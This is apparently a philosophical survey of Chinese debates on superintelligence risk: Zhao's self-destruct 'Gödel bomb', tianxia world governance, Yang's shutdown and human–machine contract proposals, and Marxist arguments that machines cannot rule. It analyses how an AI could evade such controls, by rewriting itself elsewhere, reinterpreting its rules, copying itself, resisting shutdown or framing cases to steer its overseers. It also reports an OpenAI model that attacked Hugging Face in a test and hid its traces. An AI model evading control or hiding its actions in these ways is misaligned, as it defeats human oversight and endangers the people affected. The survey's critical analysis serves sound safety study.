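This condition is hard to reconcile with the claim that all hostility comes from human desires and values. If a machine might fight us because it needs electricity, that need alone can give it a motive for conflict that it did not learn from us.

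Abundance also lasts only while demand stays below supply. Humanity uses energy at an average rate of about 20 terawatts, and sunlight reaches the Earth's surface at roughly 90,000 terawatts, about 4,500 times as much. That is a little more than twelve doublings. If a machine economy started at today's human consumption and doubled its energy use every five years, it would need all the sunlight reaching the Earth's surface in about sixty years, leaving none for crops.

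Cheap energy would still give people more time and reduce what a machine could gain from a takeover. It would not help with a machine that feared being switched off, because people could still switch it off however much solar power was available.

### The Gödel bomb

Zhao's technical condition is that the machine contain a "Gödel bomb" that destroys it if it tries to modify its own programming. The name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how statements in a mathematical system can refer to the system itself. For a suitable system of arithmetic, he constructed a sentence that amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence". If the system proved the sentence, the sentence would be false, so a system that proves only truths cannot prove it, and the sentence is therefore true.

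The bomb uses self-reference for a different purpose. Suppose the designers begin with a rule that the machine must never break, such as "stop when a human orders it". They add a guard, which wipes the whole system if anything tries to alter the rule. A clever machine would remove the guard first and then the rule, so the designers make the guard protect itself as well, by wiping the system if anything tries to remove the guard. The machine can then remove neither safely, and it must either obey or destroy itself. This is true whether or not it fears destruction, because the guard works mechanically.

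The trap works only if the machine has to edit itself to escape. It could instead write a new program elsewhere, with neither the rule nor the guard. The designers might then forbid it to write any program that could disobey, but the guard would have to recognize such programs. The mathematician Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no general procedure can do this for every possible program. Blocking all programming would be reliable, but it would make the machine useless for much of what people want from it.

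Learning is a further difficulty because a neural network learns by changing the numbers that determine its behavior. If the guard treats these changes as self-modification, it will destroy the machine as soon as the machine starts learning, but if it permits them, the machine might learn to disobey without touching the protected code.

Zhao's own theory of language creates the worst problem for the bomb. He thinks a self-conscious machine could reinterpret all its programs in a language of its own. It could then keep the sentence "stop when a human orders it" as the designers wrote it and change only what it counts as a human or an order. The guard checks the text, so it would find nothing wrong. The bomb could therefore work against an AI that could only edit its code, but not against the kind Zhao considers most dangerous.

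Zhao held on to the idea for some years. Zhou finds self-destruct mechanisms in the second chapter of the 2022 book. *ASI*, a report led by the Fudan University philosopher Yang Qingfeng and released by the university in April 2025, still listed Gödel bombs among the philosophical responses to superintelligence (Yang, 2025). By September, Yang was describing the bomb as a thought experiment that Zhao had abandoned, but he gives no reason in the abstract. Yang thinks the bomb would fail. He would prefer a superintelligence that treats humans as its highest end and shuts itself down when they ask.

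Zhao has not announced a replacement. In a 2026 comment recommending Yang's book on superintelligence, he wrote that all the strategies for responding have shortcomings and may prove ineffective (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *New Book Release丨Artificial Superintelligence*, 2026).

### Tianxia and the power to forbid

Zhao's remaining condition is a political system he calls tianxia. The word means "all under heaven" and is an old Chinese term for the whole world under one order. Zhao has long used it for a future world system that excludes nobody. In the AI book, he argues that only such a system can manage the risks of technology, because only it could control capital and power. It would use global authority to limit dangerous work anywhere. Tianxia is the only one of his three conditions that comes from Chinese tradition.

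The case for a worldwide authority rests on the risks of stopping alone. A company that gives up a dangerous line of research may lose its market to a competitor that continues, and a government that forbids the research may lose a military advantage. Each can honestly say that stopping alone would achieve little. A public statement in October 2025 calling for a halt to superintelligence had more than 130,000 signatures by the following February, according to Yang and colleagues, but it could not force any laboratory to stop. Marxists might propose a different remedy, since Yuan's *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?* traces AI's risks to the mode of production that determines its use.

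Bostrom also argued for stronger world government in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), without drawing on tianxia or any other Chinese philosophy. He asked what would happen if someone discovered a technology that destroys civilization by default, and concluded that humanity would need far more preventive policing and global governance.

Tianxia rules out some remedies that Bostrom's argument would allow. Suppose a group of rich democracies agreed to limit their own AI research and keep advanced chips away from China. This might lower the risk for a while, and someone concerned only with safety could support it. But it would not be tianxia, because it leaves China outside. Zhao's principle also supplies a practical objection, since China would have a strong reason to build its own chips and little reason to accept the limits. The same objection would apply to a Chinese alliance that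 shut out the United States.

A system without outsiders still needs somebody in charge. *Berlin debates*, by Zhao, Feger and colleagues, records a discussion of tianxia between Zhao and other philosophers at the Free University of Berlin in November 2019, which covered equality, democracy and human rights. In 2008, the political scientist William Callahan had asked whether tianxia would go beyond hegemony or be a new version of it, with China at the top. AI makes these questions more pressing because the authority would need to know where the world's most powerful chips were and what people were running on them. It would also have to inspect military laboratories in Beijing and Washington, and shut them down over the objections of both governments.

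If one country ran this authority, the others would see it as conquest. A council in which every great power had a veto would be easier to accept, but the countries with the most dangerous laboratories could then use their vetoes to protect those laboratories. Zhao might prefer officials who answer to the world as a whole, but they would still need a police force stronger than any army that might resist it. Such a government would have no outside, which is supposed to mean that it has no enemies, but unhappy citizens would also have nowhere to go.

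The authority would probably use AI to watch so many computers, and a superintelligence that gained control of it would control enforcement everywhere. Separate states would find it harder to agree on a ban, but a superintelligence that deceived one of them would still have to deal with the others.

Tianxia would also be hard to create in time without trust between governments, and governments that trusted one another enough to create it could probably stop the AI race anyway. A narrower agreement might be feasible. Very few companies can manufacture the most advanced chips, so the countries that host them and the countries that buy most of the chips could limit the largest training runs and let inspectors check compliance. Any of these countries could withdraw later, which is why Zhao wants something more permanent. But the agreement would need far fewer signatures than a world government,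 and its inspectors would have authority only over computers.

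## Other Chinese philosophers on superintelligence

Several Chinese ethicists also defend restricting machines before they become dangerous, for example by limiting the largest training runs. Their arguments do not rely on Zhao's theory of self-awareness or his idea of a world government. Other philosophers doubt that a superintelligence is coming, and at least one welcomes how AI will change our idea of ourselves.

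### Limits set in advance

He Huaihong, an ethicist at Peking University, argued in 2018 that limiting what machines can do, above all their ability to use force, should come before trying to give them good values. This order makes sense because people disagree about values and cannot easily check which ones a machine has, but they can check whether it is connected to weapons.

Hou (侯, 2022), in *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について* ("The current state of AI ethics research in China"), describes a similar proposal that Du Yanyong made in 2016. Du wanted to limit where people use AI and how intelligent it becomes, arguing that AI would bring unpredictable risks even if it never surpassed humans. Limits on use are easier to enforce, since an inspector can see whether a hospital lets a program prescribe drugs. Intelligence has no such visible boundary, and a system that can design medicines can also design poisons.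 Limiting autonomy also makes AI less useful. AI agents can now do software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, but a company loses much of that benefit if it makes them stop for approval every few minutes.

JeeLoo Liu used the *Analects* to work out how a restricted machine should behave. Her robot puts loyalty to its assigned role first, and it should generally do nothing if acting and not acting would both harm someone. In the trolley problem, a robot driving the tram would divert it, but a robot passing by would not touch the switch. Hou reports Fang Xudong's objection that a machine this restricted would have to be so unintelligent that it would no longer be AI. Fang also thought it would be morally indifferent. Mencius said that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion, whereas Liu's robot might not help because rescuing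 children was not its job.

Wang and Zhang also rely on Chinese sources in *The "Possibility" and "Oughtness" of AI Development*. They argue that not everything technology makes possible ought to be done, and appeal to the traditional principle that the Dao should govern technique. They want assessments before decisions and periodic reviews afterwards. The principle is a reason to hold the assessments, but it does not specify which projects should be refused.

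### Doubts about the prospect

In 2019 Chen Xiaoping, who headed the ethics committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, dismissed the prospect of rule by AI in the short term. According to Hou, he said that AI specialists had not predicted it and that no firm evidence showed it was bound to happen. The first reason no longer holds, since Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both eminent AI specialists, now warn about superintelligence. The second is still true, but certainty is too high a standard, because people insure their houses without evidence that a fire is certain. Chen accepted that the long-term risk deserved scientific study.

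He also argued that slowing an industry because it has problems only delays solving them. This is reasonable when developers can learn from their mistakes, as with a faulty diagnostic program, but not when a mistake would kill everyone.

Xu Yingjin, a philosopher at Fudan University, does not regard deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots, as a route to general intelligence, because it needs enormous amounts of data while people can learn from a few examples. That gap remains in 2026, when developers train large models on trillions of words and a child hears fewer than a hundred million before adolescence. But his conclusion has held up poorly. Although inefficient learning makes capable systems expensive to build, deep learning has produced ones that write software, converse in dozens of languages and prove new theorems.

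Other sceptics focus on consciousness. Duan Weiwen called AI a "quasi-subject" in 2017 because its apparent agency is a functional imitation that people designed. Liu Yong'an argued in 2021 that AI is not a moral agent because it lacks felt experience. Both could be right about the machines of 2026, but their arguments bear on whether we can hold a machine responsible, not on whether it can carry out a plan, which it can do even if it only imitates planning.

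Some scholars treat superintelligence mainly as a story that industry and the media have constructed. Yang (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Resolution of Ontological Dilemmas*, replies that dwelling on the story distracts from what superintelligence would mean for human existence. This reply explains why superintelligence would matter if it arrived but gives a sceptic no reason to expect it, so evidence about what AI systems can do is a better answer.

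### The end of being special

A contributor to *Intelligence and Wisdom*, Bing Song's 2021 collection of essays by Chinese philosophers, argues that AI brings the end of humanity in the limited sense that humans will survive as a species but lose the belief that something essential sets them apart. Copernicus removed them from the centre of the universe, Darwin took away their separate creation, and Freud cast doubt on their rationality. Their superior intelligence still set them apart until machines began to surpass it.

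According to the essay, Chinese accounts of human distinctiveness are no more successful. Mencius thought that only humans have a heart that cannot bear others' suffering, but developers can program a medical robot to stop when it detects suffering. Xunzi pointed to people's ability to form communities, but military robots can coordinate too. Mencius would probably reject the medical robot example, since stopping when it detects suffering is different from being unable to bear it.

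The contributor thinks people should celebrate the change. The *Zhuangzi*'s gardener was right to refuse the well-sweep only if simplicity is essential to being human, and the contributor denies that humans have ever found such an essence. The gardener could answer that he values his simplicity whether or not it is essential to anyone else.

The essay then concludes that AI's primary goal must be to benefit humanity. This seems odd if humans are not special, but the Confucian idea of graded love, which the contributor discusses for another purpose, could explain it. A daughter puts her own father first without believing he is better than other fathers. People could likewise build machines to serve people without thinking themselves superior. But a superintelligence could reason the same way and put its own kind first.

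### Yang Qingfeng's break in the rock

Yang Qingfeng, the Fudan philosopher who doubted Zhao's Gödel bomb, thinks superintelligence will differ in kind from earlier AI. In *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis* (2025), he rejects the usual view that narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence are stages on one path. He compares AI's development to a rock with cracks that have not yet split it. The technological crack is the change from tool to agent. The philosophical crack opens when machines become subjects of knowledge, and the ontological crack opens when they transform human existence.

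Yang's main technical example is RT-2, a Google DeepMind model that controls robots. Researchers trained it on robot movements and on images and text from the internet, and it could select an object to use as an improvised hammer. Yang sees a degree of agency in this and even a possible route to machine consciousness. This choice is good evidence of flexible problem-solving, but little evidence of consciousness.

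Steady progress in building machines can also lead to a sudden change in what they do, just as water warms gradually and then boils. ShanghaiTech's *从 AGI 到 ASI* (2026) ("From AGI to ASI") predicts uneven progress, but considers a series of advances driven by AI systems more likely than a single sudden explosion of intelligence. The disagreement matters for safety testing. If superintelligence grows out of present systems, developers can look for early signs of trouble and measure them from one model to the next, but if it differs in kind, those measurements may be of little use.

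Yang calls the change a "leap" of existence, borrowing from the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, who wrote about Abraham's willingness to sacrifice his son because he trusted God. Yang writes that people can trust ordinary AI conditionally, but perhaps they can only trust a superintelligence unconditionally. This suggestion is dangerous because Abraham already believed that God was good, whereas people would have to find out whether a machine was, and unconditional trust would give them no reason to keep checking.

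### Must a machine die for its makers?

Yang's shutdown proposal, by contrast, depends on people being able to withdraw their trust. He imagines that a superintelligence ordered to shut down might freeze in fear, copy itself elsewhere or talk people out of the order. In *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence*, he argues that it should switch itself off, because its supreme principle should be that humans are ends. He likens such a shutdown to human self-sacrifice.

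The principle comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that we must never treat humanity merely as a means. It does not imply that a machine should obey people. If a superintelligence runs a hospital's ventilators and a drunken technician orders it to shut down, treating the patients as ends is a reason to refuse. A less scrupulous machine could use the same reasoning to refuse every order, since it could always point to someone it was helping. Yang needs a separate rule about whose shutdown orders count, and the machine must follow that rule even when it thinks an order is a mistake.

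Kant's ethics also raises a problem about how people may treat the machine, because he based human dignity on rational nature, not on membership of a species. Yang describes superintelligence as a new subject and a new "other". If it were a rational subject in Kant's sense, it would be an end too, and people could not demand its death merely for their convenience. JeeLoo Liu raised a related objection to Kantian robots, that building a moral agent for our own use treats it as a means.

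Yang also does not explain how to make a superintelligence keep the principle. He objects that aligning a superintelligence would require the weak to defeat the strong, but his own proposal faces the same problem. He earlier told Xinmin Weekly (2025) that designers should build some rigid values into humanoid robots but not limit their capacity to evolve, and should leave them some room for unsupervised learning. This is close to the opposite of Du's advice. A robot that keeps evolving could stop following the rule that it must switch itself off.

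### Contracts between humans and machines

*Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, a Fudan University report (Yang, Chen et al., 2026), proposes "intelligent contracts" between people and superintelligence. It begins with the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk's idea that human life takes place inside shared "spheres", from the intimate bubble of two lovers to the foam of modern society. AI creates new spheres, and the report calls the resulting dangers "spherical risks". Its example is an American man who killed himself after forming an emotional bond with Google's chatbot Gemini. His father then sued the company.

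Sloterdijk's idea draws attention to harm that builds up within a relationship, even if the software never malfunctions. Yang and colleagues also claim that nobody can assign probabilities to such risks. That goes too far, because researchers could follow thousands of users and record how many become isolated or suicidal. The case involves Gemini, an existing chatbot, so it is poor evidence that this kind of risk is unique to superintelligence.

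Yang and colleagues draw on Thomas Hobbes for the contract. Hobbes argued that people escape a war of all against all by giving up some liberty to a sovereign. Yang and colleagues consider a contract made out of fear unstable, because a party that becomes strong enough can leave. They prefer a "positive" contract that both sides keep revising, in which a superintelligence and a person who refuses all AI enhancement have equal votes. They reason that unequal votes would turn the contract into a command, and that a superintelligence would have no reason to obey weaker humans.

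A superintelligence might have no reason to obey a vote. Hobbes thought that agreements without a sword to enforce them were only words, and equal voting provides no means of enforcement. A superintelligence could also outvote most countries by making a billion copies of itself. The report also reserves the final decision for humanity, which is incompatible with giving machines an equal vote on the contract's terms.

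### Behind a locked door

The report's practical scheme leaves the final decision to people. For example, a security robot in an apartment block might hear an old man calling for help behind a locked door. One of its rules requires it to break down the door to rescue him, while another, which protects property, forbids it.

The robot's monitor compares how well its current model and a reference model predict each item of incoming data, such as a word. If the current model gave an item probability *p* and the reference model gave it *q*, the monitor adds ln(*q*/*p*) to a running total that the report calls moral friction. With *q* = 0.4 and *p* = 0.2, it adds ln 2, or about 0.69. That is above the threshold of 0.5 in the report's sample code, so the robot would stop and pass the problem to a slower system based on logic.

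In ordinary logic, a contradiction lets you prove anything. If the robot must break the door, then either it must break the door or it must flood the building. If it is also false that the robot must break the door, then it must flood the building. A four-valued logic avoids this by letting a statement be true, false, both or neither. The system marks "the robot must break the door" as both. The last step then fails, because a statement that is false can also be true.

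The system next tries to prove that the two rules are equivalent at a more abstract level. If it cannot, it suspends the decision, and a small language model explains the conflict to a committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public. If the committee decides that life comes before property, its ruling becomes a new axiom, and the next robot to face the same conflict breaks down the door.

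The old man may be dead by the time the committee decides. Suspending the decision leaves the door shut, as the property rule requires, so the pause favours property over his safety. In Mencius's example of a child about to fall into a well, the child would fall in before the committee met. The committee could decide in advance how to handle emergencies, but Chinese law, like many other legal systems, already excuses some damage done to avert a greater danger.

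The monitor could also miss the conflict, because it measures how unexpected the words are, not how hard the choice is. Both models have probably seen "Help, I've fallen" many times and would predict it about equally well, producing almost no friction, while a joke in an unfamiliar dialect might trigger the monitor. Yang and colleagues aim to detect more than 90% of conflicts and to have the committee understand and decide more than 95% of those it receives. A system that barely met both targets would handle about 86% of conflicts properly (0.9 × 0.95).

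A further problem with a superintelligence is that the committee would depend on the machine's account of the conflict. A system much cleverer than the members could describe the case so that only one ruling seemed reasonable. The members would understand the description and reach a decision, so the report's own measure would count this as a success. The scheme is better suited to an office assistant that is unsure whether to release a confidential file and can wait for a ruling.

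### The physician and the duke

Most of the philosophy in Yang's work comes from Kant, Hobbes, Sloterdijk and Kierkegaard. Di Toro (2026) observes in *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool* that Chinese essays on AI ethics refer to Western philosophy very often, while European and North American authors show little interest in Confucianism or Buddhism.

The Fudan report draws on Chinese sources in its account of how risks develop. Yang and colleagues quote the *Book of Changes*, where treading on hoarfrost means solid ice will soon follow. They also retell a story from the *Han Feizi*, a classic of political thought from the third century BCE. The physician Bian Que repeatedly warns Duke Huan of Cai about a disease as it spreads from his skin to his muscles and then to his intestines and stomach. The duke feels well and ignores him. When the disease reaches the bone marrow, Bian Que runs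 away because nothing more can be done.

The report uses this to classify AI risks by how far they have progressed as well as by how severe they are. Ethical guidelines are enough for a risk in the skin, while risks in the muscles and stomach call for regulation and stricter institutional controls. A regulator using this scheme would take a minor fault more seriously if it was spreading, which a fixed list of high-risk and low-risk uses does not encourage. The idea is not exclusively Chinese, since engineers also watch for small faults that grow, but here the old texts do support a specific change in how officials would sort risks.

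The report assigns legal action to the stage when the disease has reached the bone marrow and Bian Que flees. If the analogy holds, the law would come too late to help, so legislators should act much earlier. The story also fits poorly with Yang's claim that superintelligence is a break from earlier AI. The duke dies of the same disease that began in his skin, and Bian Que could have cured him because he recognized it at that stage.

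## The Marxist argument that machines cannot rule humans

Yuan Wei, of the School of Marxism at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, believes that Zhao and others who fear rule by machines have misunderstood what AI is. In *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?* (February 2021), he quotes Zhao's warning that AI could end humanity, or at least human history, and a similar one from the physicist Stephen Hawking. He argues that all such fears contain a hidden assumption that AI is a kind of person whose abilities exceed ours in every respect. He sets out to show first that AI is not a person, and then that its real dangers depend on the kind of society that uses it.

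### Practice and objectification

Yuan uses "practice" to mean activity in which people deliberately change the world, in forms that depend on their society and period. He thinks practice makes humans human even more than reason does, and he cites Friedrich Engels's statement that labour created man. Engels meant that our ape ancestors became human largely through work.

Objectification happens when people put their abilities into objects through practice. A woman who builds a boat, for example, shapes the hull according to her knowledge of the river and what she wants from the boat. When the hull leaks, she learns how that timber swells. Yuan calls the whole process two-way objectification because the work changes the builder as well as the boat.

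Yuan argues that practice requires purpose, creativity and self-awareness, and that AI has none of these. For purpose, he relies on Marx's remark that even the worst architect is better than the best bee, because the architect first builds the structure in his head. An AI program either follows rules that programmers wrote or "learns" by following an algorithm, which Yuan regards as obeying instructions indirectly. He says the algorithm limits what the program can learn, so the program cannot invent anything or find a method outside those limits. It also lacks self-awareness. AlphaGo, for example, defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 without knowing that it was playing Go.

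In Yuan's account, AI also fails at objectification. It has no ideals or needs to put into its work, not even an animal's need for food, and working on things does not improve its understanding. It is therefore a product of human practice, like the boat. Yuan calls it "machine 2.0", an upgraded machine that replaces some mental as well as physical labour. Yuan considers it obvious that it cannot surpass humans in every respect or rule them.

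### Does AI only follow instructions?

A computer follows its program at every step, but the program that trains a language model specifies how to adjust billions of numbers after each example, not what the finished model will do. 观察者网's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报：异类心智正在诞生，恐将脱离掌控* (2026), a Chinese news report on an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes his view that developers grow modern AI more than they design it. Pachocki also admitted that no laboratory had solved the problem of monitoring and aligning such systems. So even if AI only executes instructions, it may still do things its developers did not intend.

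Marx's example of the architect also poses a problem for Yuan's argument. An AI agent that writes out a plan for a piece of software before writing the code has something like the architect's drawing. Its user supplies the aim, as a client does for an architect. Some companies now give AI much broader aims. In an interview with *People's Daily Overseas Edition* (2026), Li Dehao, who runs a digital industry institute in Guangdong, described business models that give AI lasting goals, such as operating independently and continuing to earn revenue. An agent with a goal like that has to choose many smaller goals itself, without anyone approving each one.

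In the Party magazine *Red Flag Manuscripts*, Yang Jianlei (2026) draws on historical materialism to describe AI as materialized labour and a new instrument of production, and treats panic about machines replacing humans as a misunderstanding. Yang also writes that machines have evolved from tools that passively execute into agents that actively collaborate. Both descriptions can be accurate, but then calling AI a tool no longer implies that it will wait for orders.

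Yuan could still say that the architect has his own reasons for taking the job, such as needing to pay rent or enjoying the work. There is no good evidence that today's AI wants anything in this way. If that is what Yuan means by purpose, he may be right that AI lacks it.

### Creativity after the proofs of 2026

Yuan recounts that in the 1950s a program called the Logic Theorist proved 38 of the 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*. This did not threaten his view, because Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had already proved them in the book. The proofs announced in 2026, however, were of conjectures that humans had not already proved. In October, OpenAI announced that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In November, the newsletter Understanding AI reported that the Anthropic mathematician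 Levent Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this conjecture about prime numbers since 1859.

Yuan's claim that AI cannot produce anything new or find new methods is false, even though Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way and the proof was a joint achievement. A defender of Yuan might answer that a proof only follows from axioms by fixed rules, so the AI never left the range its makers had set. But human proofs follow from axioms in the same way, and few people would conclude that mathematicians are not creative.

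Zhou Guoping (2026) makes a weaker argument in *人工智能时代，精神能力更加宝贵* ("In the age of AI, mental abilities are more precious"). He accepts that AI surpasses people in many fields, but he thinks that creativity has levels and denies that machine learning can produce revolutionary work like that of Newton, Einstein or Shakespeare. He argues that AI accepts the consensus even when it is wrong, so an AI in Galileo's time would have insisted that the sun goes around the earth and found Galileo guilty.

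The proofs do not refute Zhou Guoping, since they answered questions that human mathematicians had already asked. Researchers could test his claim by training a model only on texts and astronomical tables from before Copernicus and seeing whether it ever suggested that the earth moves. But almost no human would meet his standard either. The standard also has little bearing on whether AI is dangerous, because an AI could break into a power grid or copy itself onto other computers without founding a new physics.

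Wang Weiguang, a senior Marxist philosopher and the president of the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, defends a weaker version of the argument. In the abstract of a 2026 article, which Cowhig (2026) translated in *Limitations of AI 'Intelligence' and Marxist Philosophy*, he lists what human thought has and AI lacks, including self-awareness, a social character and a basis in practice, but not creativity. He accepts that AI can "greatly surpass human thought", though he thinks it will have difficulty replacing human thought completely.

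His conclusion is nevertheless as confident as Yuan's. He writes that humanity can create AI and "will surely also be capable of controlling it". That doesn't follow. Settlers released rabbits in Australia in the nineteenth century and could not control them afterwards. Marx and Engels themselves compared bourgeois society to a sorcerer who can no longer control the powers he has called up, and the Marxist theory of alienation describes products that come to dominate their makers.

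### Catastrophe without practice

The most defensible part of Yuan's account is the claim that AI has no desires of its own and no awareness of what it is doing. His evidence on awareness is mainly Searle's argument about a computer handling Chinese characters, which philosophers still dispute. Even if the claim is true, Yuan needs a further premise, that only something capable of practice could overpower humanity, and he does not defend it. He assumes that anyone who fears AI must think it is a person, so he thinks showing that it is not a person is enough to answer the fear.

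Yuan's argument is strongest on the question of what counts as ruling. Ruling does seem to require aims, since a ruler gives orders to bring something about. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century alone, without purpose or understanding, and nobody would say that it ruled the world. The argument therefore does more to exclude a machine ruler than a machine disaster. It does not entirely exclude a machine ruler, because if an unconscious program decided who got food and work, and nobody could switch it off, the people living under it would gain little from learning that it did not understand its decisions.

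Fang Shimin, a popular science writer, shares something like Yuan's low opinion of machine intelligence but seriously fears accidents. In *人工智能的危险究竟会有多大？* ("How great is the danger of AI, really?"), Fang (2026) writes that today's AI has no real intelligence and that people who expect a superintelligence to exterminate humanity have consumed too much science fiction. Fang still thinks AI could escape control and cause a major disaster. Fang believes this is becoming more likely because AI can now write programs, and companies want to use this ability to let models improve themselves without human intervention.

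Fang's example is an OpenAI model that attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test and deleted the traces. OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it. Yuan holds that AI itself is harmless and that every danger comes from how people use it. This case doesn't clearly fit either category, because OpenAI chose to run the test but nobody was using the model to attack Hugging Face. Yuan could broaden "use" to include accidents that the user neither wanted nor noticed. His reassurance would then depend entirely on his claim that the right kind of society keeps the dangers of use small.

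### Does socialism keep the risks small?

Yuan accepts that people could destroy humanity by combining AI with nuclear weapons, and believes this danger really explains Hawking's fear. He argues that how people use AI depends on who owns it and what their society values, and that the mode of production determines both. Under capitalism, he says, the owners use AI to make a profit, with results ranging from unemployment and the sale of private data to war. Under socialism, he says, AI serves the whole of society, creating wealth and free time for everyone.

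Yuan says some risks remain even then, such as people using AI against one another in personal conflicts, but he considers them much smaller than the capitalist ones, controllable, and no threat to human survival. He believes that China, as a socialist country, has resolved the major risks at their root and should seize the opportunity to develop AI.

This part of the argument does affect a risk judgment, because it implies that catastrophe is less likely in one group of countries than in another. It also suggests changing who owns AI, a remedy that a safety engineer would be unlikely to propose. The argument has a plausible mechanism, since a public owner with no competitors could hold a model back for six more months of testing without losing customers.

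Profit is only one reason for haste, though. A state laboratory may hurry because it fears a foreign army or has to meet a minister's deadline, and it can also make technical mistakes. The Soviet state owned the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986. The reactor's designers had known since 1983 that lowering the control rods could briefly increase its power, but the flaw remained and the operators did not know about it. Likewise, a training method that accidentally rewards a model for deceiving its testers would do so regardless of who owned the computers.

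China also only partly fits Yuan's description of socialism. By his definition, socialism ends ownership by a minority and production mainly for private profit, yet private companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI build some of the country's leading models. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) discusses growing safety concerns about Chinese systems, including a breach of a test environment involving Moonshot's Kimi K3.

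People close to Chinese policy also describe the risks as serious. Xue Lan, an AI governance specialist at Tsinghua University, told Pekingnology that loss of control was the most concerning kind of risk and had already begun to emerge. In *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, Rao (2026) reported that China's minister of state security listed six main risks from AI, including one to the security of the political regime. As the headline indicates, Beijing, like Yuan, wants development to continue. But Beijing warns of serious dangers, whereas Yuan's reason for continuing is that socialism has dealt with them.

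### From the 1978 debate to the *Qiushi* warning

In 1978, Chinese Marxists in a field called the dialectics of nature began debating whether machines can think. The field takes its name from an unfinished work in which Engels tried to show that nature develops through contradictions, as Marxists believe society does. In China, the name came to mean the philosophy of science and technology. Scholars were still discussing AI under that name at a meeting that *Qilu Evening News* (2026) covered in November 2026. Yuan's article appeared in the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature*, and the statement that labour created man comes from an essay in Engels's work.

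Marxist ideas can be used on both sides of the debate over whether machines can think. Marxists hold that thought is a product of matter organized in a particular way, so a machine with the right organization might think. But they also hold that human thought developed through labour and social life, in which no computer has taken part. In a 1978 article, Chen Bu described AI as making the human ability to know things an object of study and then simulating it. Yuan, writing more than forty years later, quotes this to support his view that AI is a product of human practice.

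By 2026 official language had moved past the question of whether machines can think. At that year's World AI Conference, China's leader posed four questions, including "When machines begin to think, how should humans get along with them?" (Shangguan News, 2026). Qing Yuan repeats the phrase about thinking machines in the November essay in *Qiushi*. A writer determined to defend Yuan Wei's position would have avoided the phrase.

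Qing Yuan's warning that AI might develop unexpected goals and threaten human survival contradicts Yuan Wei. Yuan Wei says that AI has no goals, that extinction could come only from how people use AI under capitalism, and that socialism has removed the root of this danger. Qing Yuan attributes the uncertainty to the technology's ability to improve itself, and does not exempt socialist countries. The essay reports that criminals used AI to attack water and power systems in several cities in 2026, and that investigators traced the attacks to several countries. Qing Yuan concludes that no country can handle such risks alone.

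The warning does not rest on Marxist premises. Qing Yuan never cites Marx and does not mention practice, capitalism or who owns the models. The essay uses some of the Party's Marxist vocabulary, such as "new quality productive forces", the official term for production based on advanced technology. But the phrase appears in praise of AI's economic potential, and the warning does not depend on it. Qing Yuan appeals instead to the authority of Xi's speech at the World AI Conference, calling it the fundamental guide. Chinese leaders had already spoken of losing control in similar terms. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from an American institute that studies the dangers of superintelligence, quotes a call to keep AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse".

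The essay comes closest to a Marxist argument in its complaint about inequality. Citing World Bank figures, Qing Yuan says a few developed countries hold 87% of large models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of the industry's venture capital. A Marxist could use these figures to argue that the owners of AI will use it to dominate everyone else, but Qing Yuan compares countries rather than owners and workers, and proposes giving poorer countries computing power and training. To address the risk of losing control of AI, Qing Yuan proposes laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans, none of which would change who owns it.

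Another essay in the same issue, by Zhou Guoping, ends by citing the third volume of *Capital*, where Marx writes that the realm of freedom begins only once people no longer have to work out of necessity. Zhou hopes AI could help bring this about by taking over most labour, and maintains that AI is a machine, not a new species.

Qing Yuan's essay does not prove that the Party has rejected the older argument. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan judged that no Chinese publication of such standing had warned of existential risk so strongly. But some readers may take the essay as the journal's own opinion and not a change of policy, and some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress in AI. The sentence about human survival is harder to read as a milder claim, and *Qiushi*'s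 website reprinted it on 27 November, eleven days after the essay appeared.

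## Alienation, labour and ownership in Chinese Marxist writing on AI

Zhou Guoping hopes that AI will take over most of the work people now do out of necessity. Marx knew from factory inspectors' reports that machines had taken over much of the work in English cotton mills, but that the people who tended them often worked longer hours than before. Chinese Marxists who write about AI and jobs usually start from his explanation of this, which combines a theory of alienation with a distinction between machinery and how capitalists use it.

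### The machine and its capitalist use

In the *Economic and Philosophic Manuscripts of 1844*, Marx wrote that workers grow poorer the more wealth they produce. What they make, he wrote, confronts them "as something alien, as a power independent of the producer". For example, the cloth a weaver makes belongs to her employer. If he sells it and spends the profit on a loom that needs half as many weavers, her own work has helped put her out of a job.

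Xiao Feng, a Marxist philosopher at Shanghai University, lists four aspects of alienation in *数字技术资本化与劳动新异化* ("The capitalization of digital technology and the new alienation of labour"). Workers lose control of what they make and of the work itself. They also become estranged from their human nature, which for Marx means free and deliberate activity, and from other people, whom they meet as bosses or rivals. A weaver who enjoys her job can still be alienated in this sense, because alienation is a condition rather than a feeling.

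The distinction between machinery and its use comes from Marx's *Capital*, Volume One. A machine shortens the time a task takes, yet under capitalism it tends to lengthen the working day. A mill owner loses money whenever an expensive machine stands idle, and he wants to get full use from it before a competitor buys a better one. Marx blamed this use rather than the machine itself. If the weavers owned the loom together, they could use it to shorten their working day.

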